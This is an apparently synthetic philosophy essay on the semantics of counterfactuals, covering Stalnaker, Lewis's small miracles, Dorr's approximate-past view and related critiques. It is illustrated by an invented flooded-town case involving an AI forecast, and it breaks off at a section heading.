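# What would have happened if people had chosen differently: counterfactual truth and its use in decisions by AI systems

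## What a counterfactual claim says

A counterfactual is a claim of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". The "if" part, A, is the antecedent, and the "would" part, C, is the consequent. The antecedent is usually false, but it need not be. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), someone could argue that Jones took arsenic by pointing out that, if he had, he would be showing exactly the symptoms he shows now. Philosophers have used counterfactuals to analyse causation, harm, free action and rational choice. Outside philosophy, people rely on them whenever they blame someone for a loss or credit a policy with preventing one.

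In an invented case, a town has flood gates that can divert high water from its river into a channel across farmland. An AI system forecasts that the river will peak below the top of the embankment, and the town council keeps the gates shut because it does not want to ruin the crops needlessly. The river rises higher than forecast and the town floods. Residents who blame the council need to know whether the town would have flooded if the council had opened the gates. So does anyone who wants to know how much damage the forecast caused, but people observed only what happened with the gates shut.

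Knowing what happened to the gates and to the town is not enough to tell whether the counterfactual is true. The council did not open the gates and the town did not stay dry, so both halves of "if the council had opened the gates, the town would have stayed dry" are false, but the whole claim could still be true or false. In *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker notes that someone may know whether the baseball player Willie Mays played in the American League, and whether he hit four hundred, without knowing whether he would have hit four hundred if he had played there.

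A counterfactual claim is also easy to confuse with an indicative conditional, which concerns what is actually the case. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an indicative conditional, and it is true because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual, and it is false if Oswald acted alone. Similarly, a visitor who finds the streets under water, and hasn't heard what the council decided, can truly say "if the council opened the gates, the town flooded anyway", because she has seen the flood. The council can't use her sentence as a defence, because it leaves open what opening the gates would have done.

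An engineer answering the real question reasons from the antecedent together with other facts, such as the width of the channel and the condition of the gates. She cannot use every fact, because one of them is that the town flooded. The philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed this difficulty in 1947, using the example of a match that nobody strikes. We can infer that it would have lit if struck from the facts that it was dry and that there was oxygen in the room, but we have to leave out the fact that it stayed unlit. Goodman wanted to use only facts "cotenable" with the striking, but he could define these only as facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match. That definition relies on another counterfactual, so it is circular.

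### The closest worlds

Stalnaker imagines someone filling in an opinion survey who has to mark as true or false the statement that the United States will use nuclear weapons if China enters the Vietnam war. Extending a suggestion by F. P. Ramsey, he advises her to add the antecedent hypothetically to her beliefs, adjust them as needed to keep them consistent, and see whether they then include the consequent.

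This is a procedure for deciding whether to believe a conditional, and its result depends on what the person already believed. To turn it into a condition for truth, Stalnaker replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things might have been. On his account, a conditional is true if its consequent is true in the world where its antecedent is true and as little else as possible differs from the actual world. In symbols, a function *f* takes the antecedent A and the actual world *w* and picks out one world, *f*(A, *w*), and "if A, then C" is true at *w* exactly when C is true at *f*(A, *w*). If A is already true at *w*, *f* picks out *w* itself.

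David Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, objected that there may be no single closest world. Suppose that the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. A world where both are French and a world where both are Italian may be equally close to ours, and we need not choose between them. Lewis therefore required the consequent to be true in all of the closest worlds where the antecedent is true. But there may be no closest worlds at all. For any world where Lewis is slightly over seven feet tall, another where he exceeds seven feet by half as much seems closer to ours. To handle both cases, his final rule counts a counterfactual with antecedent A and consequent C as true if some world where A and C are both true is closer to ours than any world where A is true and C is false. The counterfactual is also vacuously true if A is impossible. For most purposes, it is enough to say that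 C must be true in the closest worlds where A is true.

For the flooded town, these are worlds with the same rain, river and channel, but in which the council opens the gates. If the town stays dry in all of them, opening the gates would have saved it.

The restriction to close worlds also explains why adding to the antecedent of a true counterfactual can produce a false one. Perhaps the town would have stayed dry if the council had opened the gates, but not if the council had opened them and a fallen tree had blocked the channel. Worlds with the tree are further off, so the shorter claim does not concern them. Some philosophers prefer an older, "strict" analysis, on which the consequent must be true in every relevant world where the antecedent is. They point out that the order of the two claims matters. Once somebody has mentioned the tree, it sounds wrong to keep insisting on the shorter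 claim. On the strict analysis, this is because mentioning the tree changes which worlds are relevant. That analysis needs an account of relevance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of its defenders rely on similarity too.

The rule for counterfactuals does not require other possible worlds to exist in the way ours does. Lewis believed that they are just as real as ours, a thesis Stalnaker discusses in *Possible Worlds*, but the rule stays the same if we treat possible worlds as mathematical constructions.

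It is harder to say which possible worlds are closest to the actual one. Lewis explained why nobody can change the council's decision and leave everything else alone. If Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon, at least some of his ambitions, the orders in his camp, the preparation of the boats and the sound of the oars would also have been different, because no possible world keeps them all fixed. In the same way, a world where the council opened the gates has different minutes of the meeting, a crew out at the winch in the rain, and ruined crops. Lewis accepted that similarity between worlds is imprecise, but he thought it could still explain counterfactuals because they are imprecise to the same degree. He granted that a counterfactual resting on overall similarity has no place in the exact sciences, which is a large concession if the question is about a river. He later ranked the kinds of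 similarity that count, which makes the rule more definite and also more open to attack.

### "Would" and "might"

An inquiry into the flood may find only that the town might have stayed dry if the council had opened the gates. This is weaker than finding that it would have stayed dry. Lewis defined "might" in terms of "would". "If A had been the case, C might have been the case" is true exactly when "if A had been the case, C would not have been the case" is false. So saying that the town might have stayed dry only denies that it would have flooded anyway. It may also be true that the town might have flooded with the gates open. The residents have then shown that the council's decision was not certainly harmless, but not that it caused the flood.

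Lewis's definition of "might" gives the wrong result under Stalnaker's rule. If the antecedent picks out exactly one world, the town either floods there or stays dry, so it must be true either that the town would have flooded or that it would have stayed dry. Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle. Combined with Lewis's definition, it makes "might have stayed dry" equivalent to "would have stayed dry", which nobody accepts. Defenders of the principle therefore take "might" to express ignorance about which "would" claim is true. The dispute matters to the council if the river's behaviour was really open, because the two sides then disagree about whether there was a fact for the inquiry to find.

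### What the speaker holds fixed

Similarity depends on which features one compares, and these vary with the conversation. W. V. Quine gave the example of Caesar in command in the Korean War. Someone discussing Caesar's ruthlessness may say that he would have used the atom bomb, while someone discussing his knowledge of weapons may say that he would have used catapults. Each claim can be true in its own conversation, but they cannot both be true in the same one.

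A case from Frank Jackson shows the same shift. A speaker who has no wish to die stands at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement. "If I jumped, I would be killed" seems true. So does "if I jumped, there would be a safety net", since she is not the sort of person who would jump without one. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow explains the conflict by what we hold fixed in each case. When we predict her death, we hold fixed the bare pavement and follow the effects of the jump. When we say there would be a net, we hold fixed her wish to live and work back to what must have led up to the jump. Jackson, however, thought that the net sentence is false as a counterfactual, and that anyone who asserts it has confused a counterfactual with an indicative conditional.

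The net sentence relies on backtracking, which is reasoning from a supposed difference at one time to differences at earlier times. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, observed that speakers often mark backtracking by their grammar, as when they say there "would have to have been" a net. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Lewis thought it acceptable to conclude that Jack would help while people are following the argument. But they soon go back to treating yesterday's quarrel as a fact that today's request could not alter, and Lewis took this to be the standard way of reading a counterfactual.

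A council under pressure might make the same argument about the flooded town. Its members open the gates only when the forecast is bad, so if they had opened them, the forecast would have to have been worse. It would have been worse because the river was higher, perhaps high enough to flood the town even with the gates open. Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion does not address the residents' complaint, which is about what opening the gates would have caused with the river as it was. Gallow calls claims about such effects causal counterfactuals, because they hold fixed whatever the antecedent does not causally influence. These are the claims that matter for judging a decision by its effects.

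The line between the two readings is less sharp than the examples suggest. In *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, Holguín and Teitel (2024) imagine people in New York who remark that if they were at Wimbledon right now, they would be enjoying the tennis. If the past were unchanged until this second, they would have crossed the Atlantic in an instant and would be bewildered or even dead. On the natural reading, the past is different enough for them to have planned and made the trip. Philosophers call such a stretch of altered past a "ramp". Holguín and Teitel think backtracking differs from the ordinary reading only in allowing longer ramps, and they doubt that any one way of reading counterfactuals should be called "standard".

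The gates could have been open at midnight only if the council had voted differently at nine and a crew had driven out at ten. Nobody would object to including those changes in the counterfactual. Including a different forecast at eight is more doubtful, and including a higher river would make it a different counterfactual. Because the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable changes is vague, anyone who uses a counterfactual to assign blame should state what they are holding fixed.

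### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians express such questions in terms of potential outcomes, which are the outcomes a case would have under each available decision. Jerzy Neyman proposed the notation in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to data from outside experiments. In the flood example, Y(0) is the outcome if the council keeps the gates shut and Y(1) is the outcome if it opens them. Each equals 1 if the town floods and 0 if it stays dry. The council kept the gates shut and the town flooded, so Y(0) = 1. If Y(1) = 0, opening the gates would have saved the town, and if Y(1) = 1, the town would have flooded either way. The effect of the decision on this town is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), but Y(1) is unknown because the gates were never opened.

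Careful record-keeping would not close this gap. A textbook section, *Problem of causal inference*, describes a patient called Joyce who would live another four years on the standard treatment but only one year after a new operation. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors never learn how long she would have lived after the operation. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and the textbook credits it to Rubin and to Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Measurements of the channel can still provide evidence about the unobserved Y(1), but only through assumptions about how the river and the gates work.

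A statistician who writes Y(1) as a single number also assumes that the town would have had one definite outcome, as Stalnaker's rule does by using a single world. To represent a town that might have flooded and might have stayed dry, the statistician has to add something to the notation, for instance by letting the outcome be a probability.

### Why determinism makes trouble

So far we have assumed that we can change the council's vote, keep the river as it was, and see what follows. If determinism is true, it is not clear that we can. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at any earlier time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens. The rainfall, the forecast and the vote would all follow from the laws and the state of the universe a billion years ago. Nobody knows whether determinism is true, but physics has not refuted it. Holguín and Teitel point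 out that two of the most popular interpretations of quantum mechanics, many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, are deterministic.

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, sets out the difficulty as an argument about a person who might have blinked at a certain moment. Applied to the council, it has three premises and a conclusion:

- *Past.* There is a true and complete description of some initial stretch of the world's history that would still have been true if the council had opened the gates.
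- *Laws.* Every true law of nature would still have been true if the council had opened the gates.
- *Closure.* If several propositions would have been true had the council opened the gates, then whatever necessarily follows from them would have been true as well.
- *Triviality.* Therefore, if determinism is true, every truth would still have been true if the council had opened the gates.

The argument is valid. Let *H* be the description that Past provides and *L* the laws. If the council had opened the gates, *H* would still have been true, by Past, and so would *L*, by Laws. Under determinism, *H* and *L* together necessitate every truth. So, by Closure, every actual truth would still have been true, including that the gates stayed shut. The ordinary supposition that the council opened the gates therefore leads to a contradiction, since the gates would have been both open and shut.

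Past requires only that some opening stretch of history, even just the first second of the universe, would have been the same if the vote had been different. People take much more than that for granted. Someone who says that if she had gone to the gym this morning it would have been her first visit in months is assuming that the past few months would have been as they actually were. The way scientists talk about experiments they did not run gives Laws similar support. Past does look obviously false to anyone who is already backtracking, that is, supposing that a different vote would have to have had different causes all the way back. Dorr therefore stipulates that the argument concerns the ordinary reading, on which the person at the window would have been killed.

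Some philosophers who think that free choice and determinism are incompatible might accept Triviality. They may hold that everyone assumes, deep down, that determinism is false, and that talk of what people would have done goes wrong without that assumption. Dorr replies that counterfactuals are also about things other than people. Given a full description of a deterministic world of dominoes and a bell, anyone can work out which dominoes would ring the bell if they fell. This reasoning is a genuine skill and works in much the same way whether or not the world is deterministic, but Triviality would make it a systematic error. Gallow adds that many good scientific explanations depend on how one thing would have varied with another, so even someone who gives up free choice has a reason to keep counterfactual claims. In the flooded town, Triviality would clear both the council and the forecasting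 system without any measurement of the river, because it implies that the town would have flooded whatever anyone had decided.

If Triviality is false and determinism may be true, we must reject at least one premise. Lewis rejects Laws. On his view, if the council had opened the gates, a small miracle would have occurred shortly before the vote, meaning a local exception to a law that holds in the actual world. Dorr rejects Past. On his view, the world would have differed, however slightly, all the way back to its beginning. Gallow accepts Laws and Past but rejects Closure.

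## Keeping the past and breaking a law

In 1979, Lewis explained how the small miracle fits into his rule of closest worlds. Much of his paper answers an objection to that rule from a 1975 review by the philosopher Kit Fine, which Pruss (2002) quotes in *David Lewis’s Counterfactual Arrow of Time*. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would start a nuclear war, but never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But our world has had no such war, so it looks much more like a world where he presses the button and some fault stops the signal than like a world in ruins. If the closest worlds are the ones that look most like ours, the counterfactual is false. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, noted that other counterfactuals with momentous consequents would come out false in the same way.

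The council could use the same argument. The town did flood, so a world where the council opens the gates but a freak blockage in the channel floods the town anyway looks more like ours than a world where the streets stay dry.

Lewis replied that general resemblance is the wrong thing to measure. His 1979 account in effect has us keep history exactly as it was until shortly before the choice, then allow a small miracle, such as a few extra neurons firing in the chooser's brain, just big enough to produce the other choice. After that, we let the actual laws run without further exceptions and see what happens. The miracle breaks the laws of our world, but it need not break the laws of the world where it happens.

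### Four criteria and four worlds

Lewis derived the procedure from four criteria of similarity, which he ranked in this order:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws.
2. Make the region of space and time where particular facts match ours exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the actual laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about greatly.

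He then compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button. He assumed that the actual laws are deterministic in both directions, so the present state of the world fixes both the past and the future.

Lewis wanted the closest world to be one that matches ours exactly until just before Nixon presses the button. A few extra neurons then fire in Nixon's brain, in one small violation of our laws of nature, and he presses it. War follows in accordance with those laws.

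A world with no miracle does better on the third criterion. But it differs from ours when Nixon presses the button, so under two-way determinism it must differ from ours at every other time too. It therefore does not match our past exactly, which matters more because the second criterion outranks the third.

Lewis answers that Fine's world needs two small miracles, one in Nixon's brain and another that breaks the wire. There is no war in that world, but it still matches ours only approximately. Nixon will write different memoirs, the wire has warmed slightly, and the movement of his finger has minutely changed the pull of gravity in China. The extra miracle counts against this world on the third criterion, and it gains only approximate similarity, which has little or no weight.

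Making the world match ours exactly after Nixon presses the button would take a second miracle. It would have to stop the signal, cool the wire, alter Nixon's memories, silence the click and put back every particle that gravity had shifted. The first criterion rules out a violation of law that large, widespread and varied.

Pruss remarks that Lewis rigged the criteria to get this result, and they rank some worlds strangely. A world with a wildly different past and exactly our future counts as closer than one that differs from ours only in having slightly more background radiation everywhere, because the extra radiation prevents an exact match anywhere. Lewis can accept this if the purpose of the criteria is to identify which counterfactuals are true, whether or not they match first impressions of similarity.

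In the river case, we keep the rain, the state of the channel and the eight o'clock forecast as they were. Shortly before the vote at nine, a small miracle changes the mind of a councillor whose vote decides the matter. The crew drives out at ten, the gates are open by midnight, and the rest follows from the actual laws. If the channel could carry enough water, the town stays dry. The council cannot appeal to a freak blockage, since that would take a second miracle and would only make the outcome resemble the actual one. But if a landslip had blocked the channel by nine, it is part of the history we keep, and the town floods. The council also cannot argue that the river would have been higher, because the river up to nine is part of that history too.

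### Why the past stays fixed

None of the four criteria refers to earlier or later times, because Lewis did not want to rule out backward causation by definition. But he also wanted to explain why the future seems open and the past closed, even if determinism is true. His explanation relies on the fact that, in our world, an event typically has a localised cause and leaves traces in many places.

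Elga's *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* gives an example of how this is supposed to work. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan. A miracle just before 8:00 could make a few extra neurons fire in her brain, so that she puts the egg back in the fridge instead. That world matches ours until the miracle and differs afterwards. We could also try to keep the future and change the past, by putting the miracle at 8:05. But by then light is carrying images of the cracking away from the house, Gretta remembers it, egg is stuck to the pan, and perhaps a neighbour has it on videotape. If Gretta never cracked the egg, the miracle apparently has to create all these traces at once.

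Lewis concluded that a world needs only a small miracle to leave the actual course of history but a very large one to join it. He believed that an event leaves many separate sets of traces, each of which is enough, together with the laws, to determine that the event happened. In this sense, an event's effects "overdetermine" it, whereas its causes seldom do. If he is right, the closest worlds share our past and depart from our future, so the fixed past and the open future follow from his account without being assumed.

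### Running the laws backwards

Elga argues that the miracle at 8:05 can be small after all. For simplicity he assumes Newton's laws, under which a process runs backwards if we reverse the velocity of every particle. Suppose we do this to the world at 8:05. The egg gives its heat back to the pan. Vibrations in the pan and sound waves in the air converge on the egg, squeeze it into a ball and throw it up into its shell, which closes around it. The laws allow this, but it depends on an extremely precise arrangement of molecules. Only a tiny proportion of the microscopic states that look like a cooked egg on a pan lead to anything like this, and they are scattered among states that do not. If we shift a few molecules in the pan, they knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads to the air, and the waves never converge, so the egg stays on the pan and cools.

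If we start with the actual state at 8:05, make the corresponding shift in a few molecules, and use the laws to work out what must have come before, we get a past in which nobody cracked the egg. It formed on the pan long ago as rotten slime and slowly became fresher, until it looked newly cooked at 8:05. The light that seems to show Gretta cracking it came from the walls and furniture of her kitchen, which happened to emit it in the right pattern. This history is bizarre, but it contains only one small violation of law, and it matches ours exactly from 8:05 onwards. Lewis had assumed that there would be no traces of the cracking just before the miracle, but in Elga's world all the traces are already there and all of them are misleading.

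The criteria then give us no reason to prefer the world where Gretta puts the egg back. Elga's world has a cooked egg in the pan at 8:05, so we can't conclude that there would have been no cooked egg if Gretta had not cracked it. Elga thinks the same argument works for milk mixing into coffee, glasses shattering, water boiling and many other everyday processes in which a disturbance spreads quickly. A river pouring over an embankment is presumably another.

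Pruss accepts the argument but points out that it concerns something not happening. It can be true that Gretta doesn't crack the egg because she was never born, or because the egg was already broken, but people who ask about her egg are thinking of an intact egg that she leaves alone. This is a good reply on behalf of the residents, who are asking about a definite act. Elga shows how a small late miracle could erase an event from the past, but producing a particular event in its place, such as a vote to open the gates, would be much harder. The reply creates a problem for Lewis, though, because he meant his rule to cover any proposition, and his theory of causation depends on supposing that causes did not occur.

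Pruss gives an example in which the supposition is positive. A one-kilogram steel ball has hung for months from a cable, one metre above a rubber pad, in a vacuum. Several torches sever the cable together, and the ball falls and rebounds to 0.9 metres. So when the ball squashes the pad furthest, the pad stores about 90 per cent of the energy of the fall, and the other 10 per cent has gone into heat and vibrations in the floor. In reverse, the pad, the heat and the vibrations together throw the ball up to one metre. If a small miracle first removes 22 per cent of the pad's energy, the pad supplies only 0.78 × 90, or about 70 per cent, of what the ball needs to reach one metre. The heat and vibrations still supply 10 per cent, so the ball rises to 0.8 metres.

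In the normal direction of time, the ball in this world is at rest for an instant at 0.8 metres, having been no higher in the previous two seconds. It then falls on the pad, where a small miracle makes everything afterwards match our world. An earlier miracle would have to get the ball down from a secure cable before anyone had the tools to cut it, and Pruss designed the case so that this would take a large violation of law. Lewis's criteria therefore favour the late miracle. They imply that if the ball had been at 0.8 metres in this way, the past would have been different and the later future the same.

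Pruss also argues against the claim that traces overdetermine their cause. Suppose an event releases an amount of energy *E*, which spreads out as a wave with no other source of energy nearby. Let *S*₁, *S*₂, …, *S*ₙ be the separate parts of the wave at some later time. On Lewis's view, each part, together with the laws, could be enough to establish that the event occurred. But all the parts combined carry only the energy *E*. If we replace *S*ₙ with something that carries less energy and leave the other parts unchanged, the total falls below *E*, and by conservation of energy the wave cannot have come from a release of *E*. So even *S*₁ to *S*ₙ₋₁ together do not guarantee that the original event occurred.

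A further problem arises if the universe has a finite past and an infinite future. A late miracle then preserves an infinite stretch of exact match, while an early one preserves only a finite stretch, so the second criterion favours the late miracle whenever the two are about equally small. Pruss thinks it absurd that cosmology should matter to everyday counterfactuals.

Even so, Pruss grants that Lewis's account works for most of the counterfactuals people use, especially those they use to make decisions. When we suppose that someone had chosen differently, we can easily place the miracle in that person's mind shortly before the choice, and we usually can't find a comparable place afterwards. Pruss thinks this is because we rarely ask about a supposition unless we can imagine an earlier process that would have made it true. To say what Queen Victoria would be doing if she were alive today,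 for example, we need to know whether she never died or has revived in her coffin. If so, the asymmetry comes from our habit of looking for causes in the past, and Lewis cannot use it to explain why the past is fixed.

I think this objection defeats the explanation but not the procedure. Someone investigating the flood can assume that causes come before their effects and require the miracle to come before the vote.

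### The transition before the choice

The procedure lets the past differ from what actually happened for a short time before the choice. This ramp keeps the miracle small. If Nixon was across the room from the button at noon, pressing it then would take a large miracle, but a much smaller one a little earlier would give him time to walk over. Nolan, in *Causal Counterfactuals and Impossible Worlds*, gives the example of a driver who supposes that she had left the road at the previous exit. She would have had to change lanes and signal first. Nolan considers how much of the ramp to include an unsolved problem.

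The stretch of the past that would have been different can be long. Pruss illustrates one of Bennett's criticisms with the example of Al Gore, who lost the American presidential election of 2000. If Gore had been president in November 2001, he would presumably have been president on inauguration day in January. This is awkward for Lewis, because ten months of the past then depend on what we suppose about November.

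Dorr considers what would happen if there were no transition. Suppose he was in his kitchen until after noon yesterday, and we ask what would have happened if he had begun driving to Princeton at noon. With the past exactly as it was, he would have jumped instantly from the kitchen into the car, and might well have crashed from the shock. More miracles could prevent the shock and fill the vacuum he left in the kitchen. But if someone had been filming there, a miracle would also have to change the recording of the minute before noon, so that it showed an empty room. The recording's content would then depend on whether he left at noon, although his leaving would not have caused it.

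The transition is easier to accept than this. Pruss observes that it fits how people think: we tend to imagine a slightly earlier event that brings about the one we are supposing, and to treat the past as fixed up to that earlier event. But Dorr argues that accepting the transition means counterfactual dependence is not enough for causation. If the driver had turned off, she would have changed lanes first, but turning off would not have caused the lane change.

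A transition can also start in the wrong place. In another of Pruss's cases, Nixon did press the button, after a decision that depended on a single neuron, but a thousand independent Soviet devices cut the cable before the signal got through. Clearly, if none of the devices had gone off, there would have been a nuclear war. But it would take a thousand miracles to stop the devices and only one to stop the neuron. So in the closest world Nixon never presses the button, the devices are never triggered, and there is no war. The problem disappears if we instead ask what would have happened if none of the devices had gone off after he pressed it.

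Something similar could happen with the council. So far we have assumed that one councillor's vote would settle the matter. If all the councillors were firmly against opening the gates, changing their minds at nine might take a large and scattered miracle, whereas a single wrong digit in the forecasting system at eight could have alarmed them all. Lewis's criteria might then favour the world with the different forecast. The river is equally high in both worlds, so the choice between them need not affect whether the town floods. It does affect whether the council would have been acting against the forecast, which matters a good deal if the inquiry is dividing blame between the council and the AI system. The inquiry should therefore ask what would have happened if the council had received the same forecast and opened the gates anyway.

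### Frank's career

Wherever we put the miracle, it makes an actual law false in the supposed world. Nolan finds this hard to accept for ordinary suppositions, such as wearing a different shirt, because these things can happen and a law of nature can't be broken. Nobody tries to change the amount of petrol in a car by changing the laws, and few people who regret an action blame the laws for it. Nolan suspects that philosophers accept miracles only because they see no workable alternative. Lewis defended his procedure in a later paper, arguing that someone in a deterministic world may be free to do something even though a miracle would occur if she did it. The procedure puts the miracle before her act, so she does not cause it.

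Dorr has a case to which this defence does not apply. Frank is a philosopher of physics who has devoted his career to defending *L*, a simple deterministic law that is true. He is debating with Nancy, who wrongly believes that *L* has isolated exceptions. Nobody has given Frank a glass of water. Suppose someone had. If the past had been the same until shortly before, *L* could not have been true, because *L* and that past together guarantee that he gets no water. Frank would then have devoted his whole career to a mistake. Likewise, if a heckler had told him that his career was a mistake, the heckler would have been right.

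One reply is that mentioning Frank's career changes the context, so that we hold *L* fixed when we normally wouldn't. Dorr answers that we reason about Frank in the ordinary way. Given the record of past debates, we might say that if someone had given him water, it would have been the fifth debate in a row in which only the defender of the true view had a glass. That claim combines the actual past with Frank's being right, and it doesn't seem to change the context. The claim about his wasted career also sounds false to people who don't know what he worked on.

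If we keep the laws and let the past vary instead, we can construct a similar but less troubling case. Dorr imagines Lavinia, who has staked her career on the claim that the first million years of history, together with *L*, entail that there is no glass on her lectern during this debate. If someone had put a glass there, her career would have been a mistake, which is not very surprising because she chose to stake it on that lectern. Although a law can be simple enough for someone to spend a lifetime defending it, nobody could stake a career on the same fact stated in the language of physics, because it would involve an enormous number of particles, each described to a huge number of decimal places.

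The conclusion about Frank would also affect how he ought to feel and act. It seems irrational to wish you had not done something if you believe things would have been worse otherwise. In Dorr's example, Mary forgets her passport, misses a conference and meets the love of her life at the airport, so she should be glad she forgot it. But if Frank accepts Lewis's account and cares most about his career, he should be glad of every foolish thing he does, because his life's work would have been a mistake if he had done anything else. The problem is worse under causal decision theory, the rule that one should choose the act that would bring about the best expected outcome. If Frank expects to buy ten lottery tickets on his way out, because he always does, then by this rule he should buy them to save his career. Bets on whether a law is true, discussed later, raise problems even for people who have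 no career at stake.

The best reply I can find for Lewis is that a law need not be true without exception. Dorr mentions that Marc Lange and Boris Kment have both allowed that a law could be false. Perhaps if someone had brought the water, *L* would still have been a law, but with a single exception in that person's brain. Frank would then have been right about which laws there are, but he would still have lost the debate, because Nancy claimed only that there were isolated exceptions.

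The engineer at the flood inquiry has less to worry about, because an exception in a councillor's brain makes no difference to how water flows, and she needs the laws to hold only from the vote onwards. But on Lewis's account she has to accept that if the council had opened the gates, the laws in her calculation would not have been true without exception. Dorr can say that they would still have been, because he lets the past differ instead.

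## Keeping the laws and changing the past

Dorr keeps the laws fixed and so, under determinism, has to let the past differ all the way back. This seems worse than allowing a small miracle, because the engineer needs to know that the rain, the forecast and the state of the channel used in her calculation would have been the same if the council had voted differently.

People who work out what would have happened use only a limited range of facts about the past, and those facts could have been the same even if the past had been slightly different. To say that if a woman had gone to the gym this morning, it would have been her first visit in months, a speaker needs to know that she had stayed away, but not where every molecule in the gym was. Dorr therefore requires the counterfactual past to match the actual past only approximately. On Dorr's view, if a councillor had voted differently, history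 until shortly before the vote would have differed from ours only in microscopic details that nobody normally reasons about. Those differences would then have grown quickly enough to change the councillor's mind.

### Small differences that stay small

Lewis had considered this idea and doubted it would work. He thought two deterministic worlds like ours could hardly stay only slightly different for long, because small differences can cause bigger ones in so many ways.

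Dorr agrees that differences tend to grow, but replies that we can always start with a smaller one. Our best deterministic theories have continuous dynamics. Let *p* be the actual state of the world at its beginning, let Φ(*x*, *p*) be the state that the laws produce from *p* after a time *x*, and let *d* measure how dissimilar two states are. Then for any period *t* and any margin ε, however small, every starting state *p*′ that is close enough to *p* satisfies

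*d*(Φ(*x*, *p*′), Φ(*x*, *p*)) < ε for every *x* from 0 to *t*.

The two histories stay within ε of each other for the whole period. For example, if a difference doubles every day and has to stay below a millimetre for thirty days, it must start below about a billionth of a millimetre. The argument works for any finite past, but not for an infinite one.

However, a world that stays close to ours until nine o'clock is useful only if the council then votes to open the gates, and perhaps every lawful history that leads to such a vote departs from ours much earlier. The growth of small differences helps Dorr here. The lawful histories that stay within ε of ours until nine spread over a wide range of states soon after, and the faster their differences grow, the more varied they become. In classical mechanics, a small ball of possible states keeps its volume as time passes. But if the dynamics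 are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, the ball stretches into a long, thin, branching strand that reaches many distant regions.

### Air in the corner

Dorr uses an example from statistical mechanics to show how varied the histories allowed by the laws can be. Air normally fills a seminar room evenly. Could the laws allow a history almost exactly like ours up to now, after which all the air rushes into one tiny corner?

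Suppose all the air in a room starts in one corner and spreads out to fill the room after a short time Δ*t*. If the velocity of every molecule is then reversed, the air still fills the room evenly at that moment, but after another Δ*t* it will all be back in the corner. The laws allow this too. Reversing velocities also preserves volumes in the space of possible states. The states in which cornered air spreads out have nonzero volume, so the states in which evenly spread air is about to gather in the corner do too.

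This shows that the future is lawful, but it could still require a bizarre past, like the slime that turned into Gretta's egg. To rule that out, Dorr relies on what he calls the Independence Conjecture. A macrostate is a set of microscopic states that agree on large-scale quantities, such as the temperature and pressure of the gas in each small cell of space. The conjecture says that once we know the present macrostate, information about past macrostates tells us almost nothing more about future ones. If we measure probability by volume within the present macrostate, then

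*P*(past and future) ≈ *P*(past) × *P*(future).

So if a tiny fraction of the states compatible with the present macrostate will send the air into the corner, roughly the same fraction of the states with the actual large-scale past will too.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Dorr doesn't expect a proof soon even for a toy model. In its favour, many chaotic systems behave like random walks when we describe them coarsely. Physicists also rely on a more general version of it to derive equations such as Boltzmann's, some of which are extraordinarily accurate. Dorr needs only that some suitable histories exist, whatever their proportion, which is much weaker than the full conjecture.

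If he is right, the laws and the approximate past also allow puffs of wind to type out *Hamlet* on his keyboard. He does not suggest that we appeal to such events in ordinary cases. If we suppose that someone on the phone were in the room with us, it is better to imagine history diverging early enough for them to have travelled here in an ordinary way, as with the New Yorkers at Wimbledon, than to imagine a freak gust carrying them in.

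But if even the air in the corner is compatible with a past almost like ours, a change of mind should be too. Scientists successfully model the firing of neurons as a chance process, like the spin of a roulette wheel. In classical models of roulette, the result depends on very fine details of the starting state. Dorr infers that a world could obey the laws, approximately match ours up to some moment, and then produce any medically possible pattern of firing within a few seconds. This would be enough to change a councillor's vote at nine while leaving the rain, the river and the eight o'clock forecast as they were. The engineer can then do the same calculation as on Lewis's account, without supposing that any law was broken.

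Some counterfactuals depend on microscopic facts. For example, "If we had aimed the electron microscope slightly further to the left, a certain gold atom would have appeared in the centre of the screen" is true only if the atom would still have been in the same position. Dorr allows the context to add the exact positions of particular atoms to the facts we hold fixed. This leaves slightly fewer worlds to choose from, but he sees every reason to expect that some will still be suitable.

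### A comet over Washington

Approximate match is harder to achieve for large, distant objects. Dorr considers the claim that if a big comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon, the United States would have been left without a president. This seems true if everyone in the line of succession was in the city. But all the big comets were too far away to arrive in time. A freak ejection of matter could speed one up only so much before destroying it. To hit Washington yesterday, a comet would have to have been on a very different path for weeks or even years.

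Astronomers would then probably have seen it coming, and the government would have evacuated the city. Dorr thinks someone who keeps the laws of nature fixed could accept this and say that the original claim is false. On this view, our usual way of judging counterfactuals sometimes misleads us about heavenly bodies, but the error would be fairly modest.

He also offers a way to keep the claim true. We could hold the Earth's approximate history fixed, including what the astronomers observed, and let the comet's history vary. For the astronomers to miss the comet, air molecules would have to deflect its light whenever the astronomers looked, or their neurons would have to fire in unusual ways. Each of these events is extremely unlikely, but because the atmosphere and people's brains are chaotic, it is reasonable to think that some lawful history contains them all.

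That keeps the claim true, but only by assuming an elaborate set of coincidences that nobody making the claim had in mind. The miracle view has a similar difficulty, since a comet appearing above Washington without a past would require a very large miracle. Decisions are easier to handle because a small change in a brain can lead to a different decision within seconds.

### Does the vote then cause the past?

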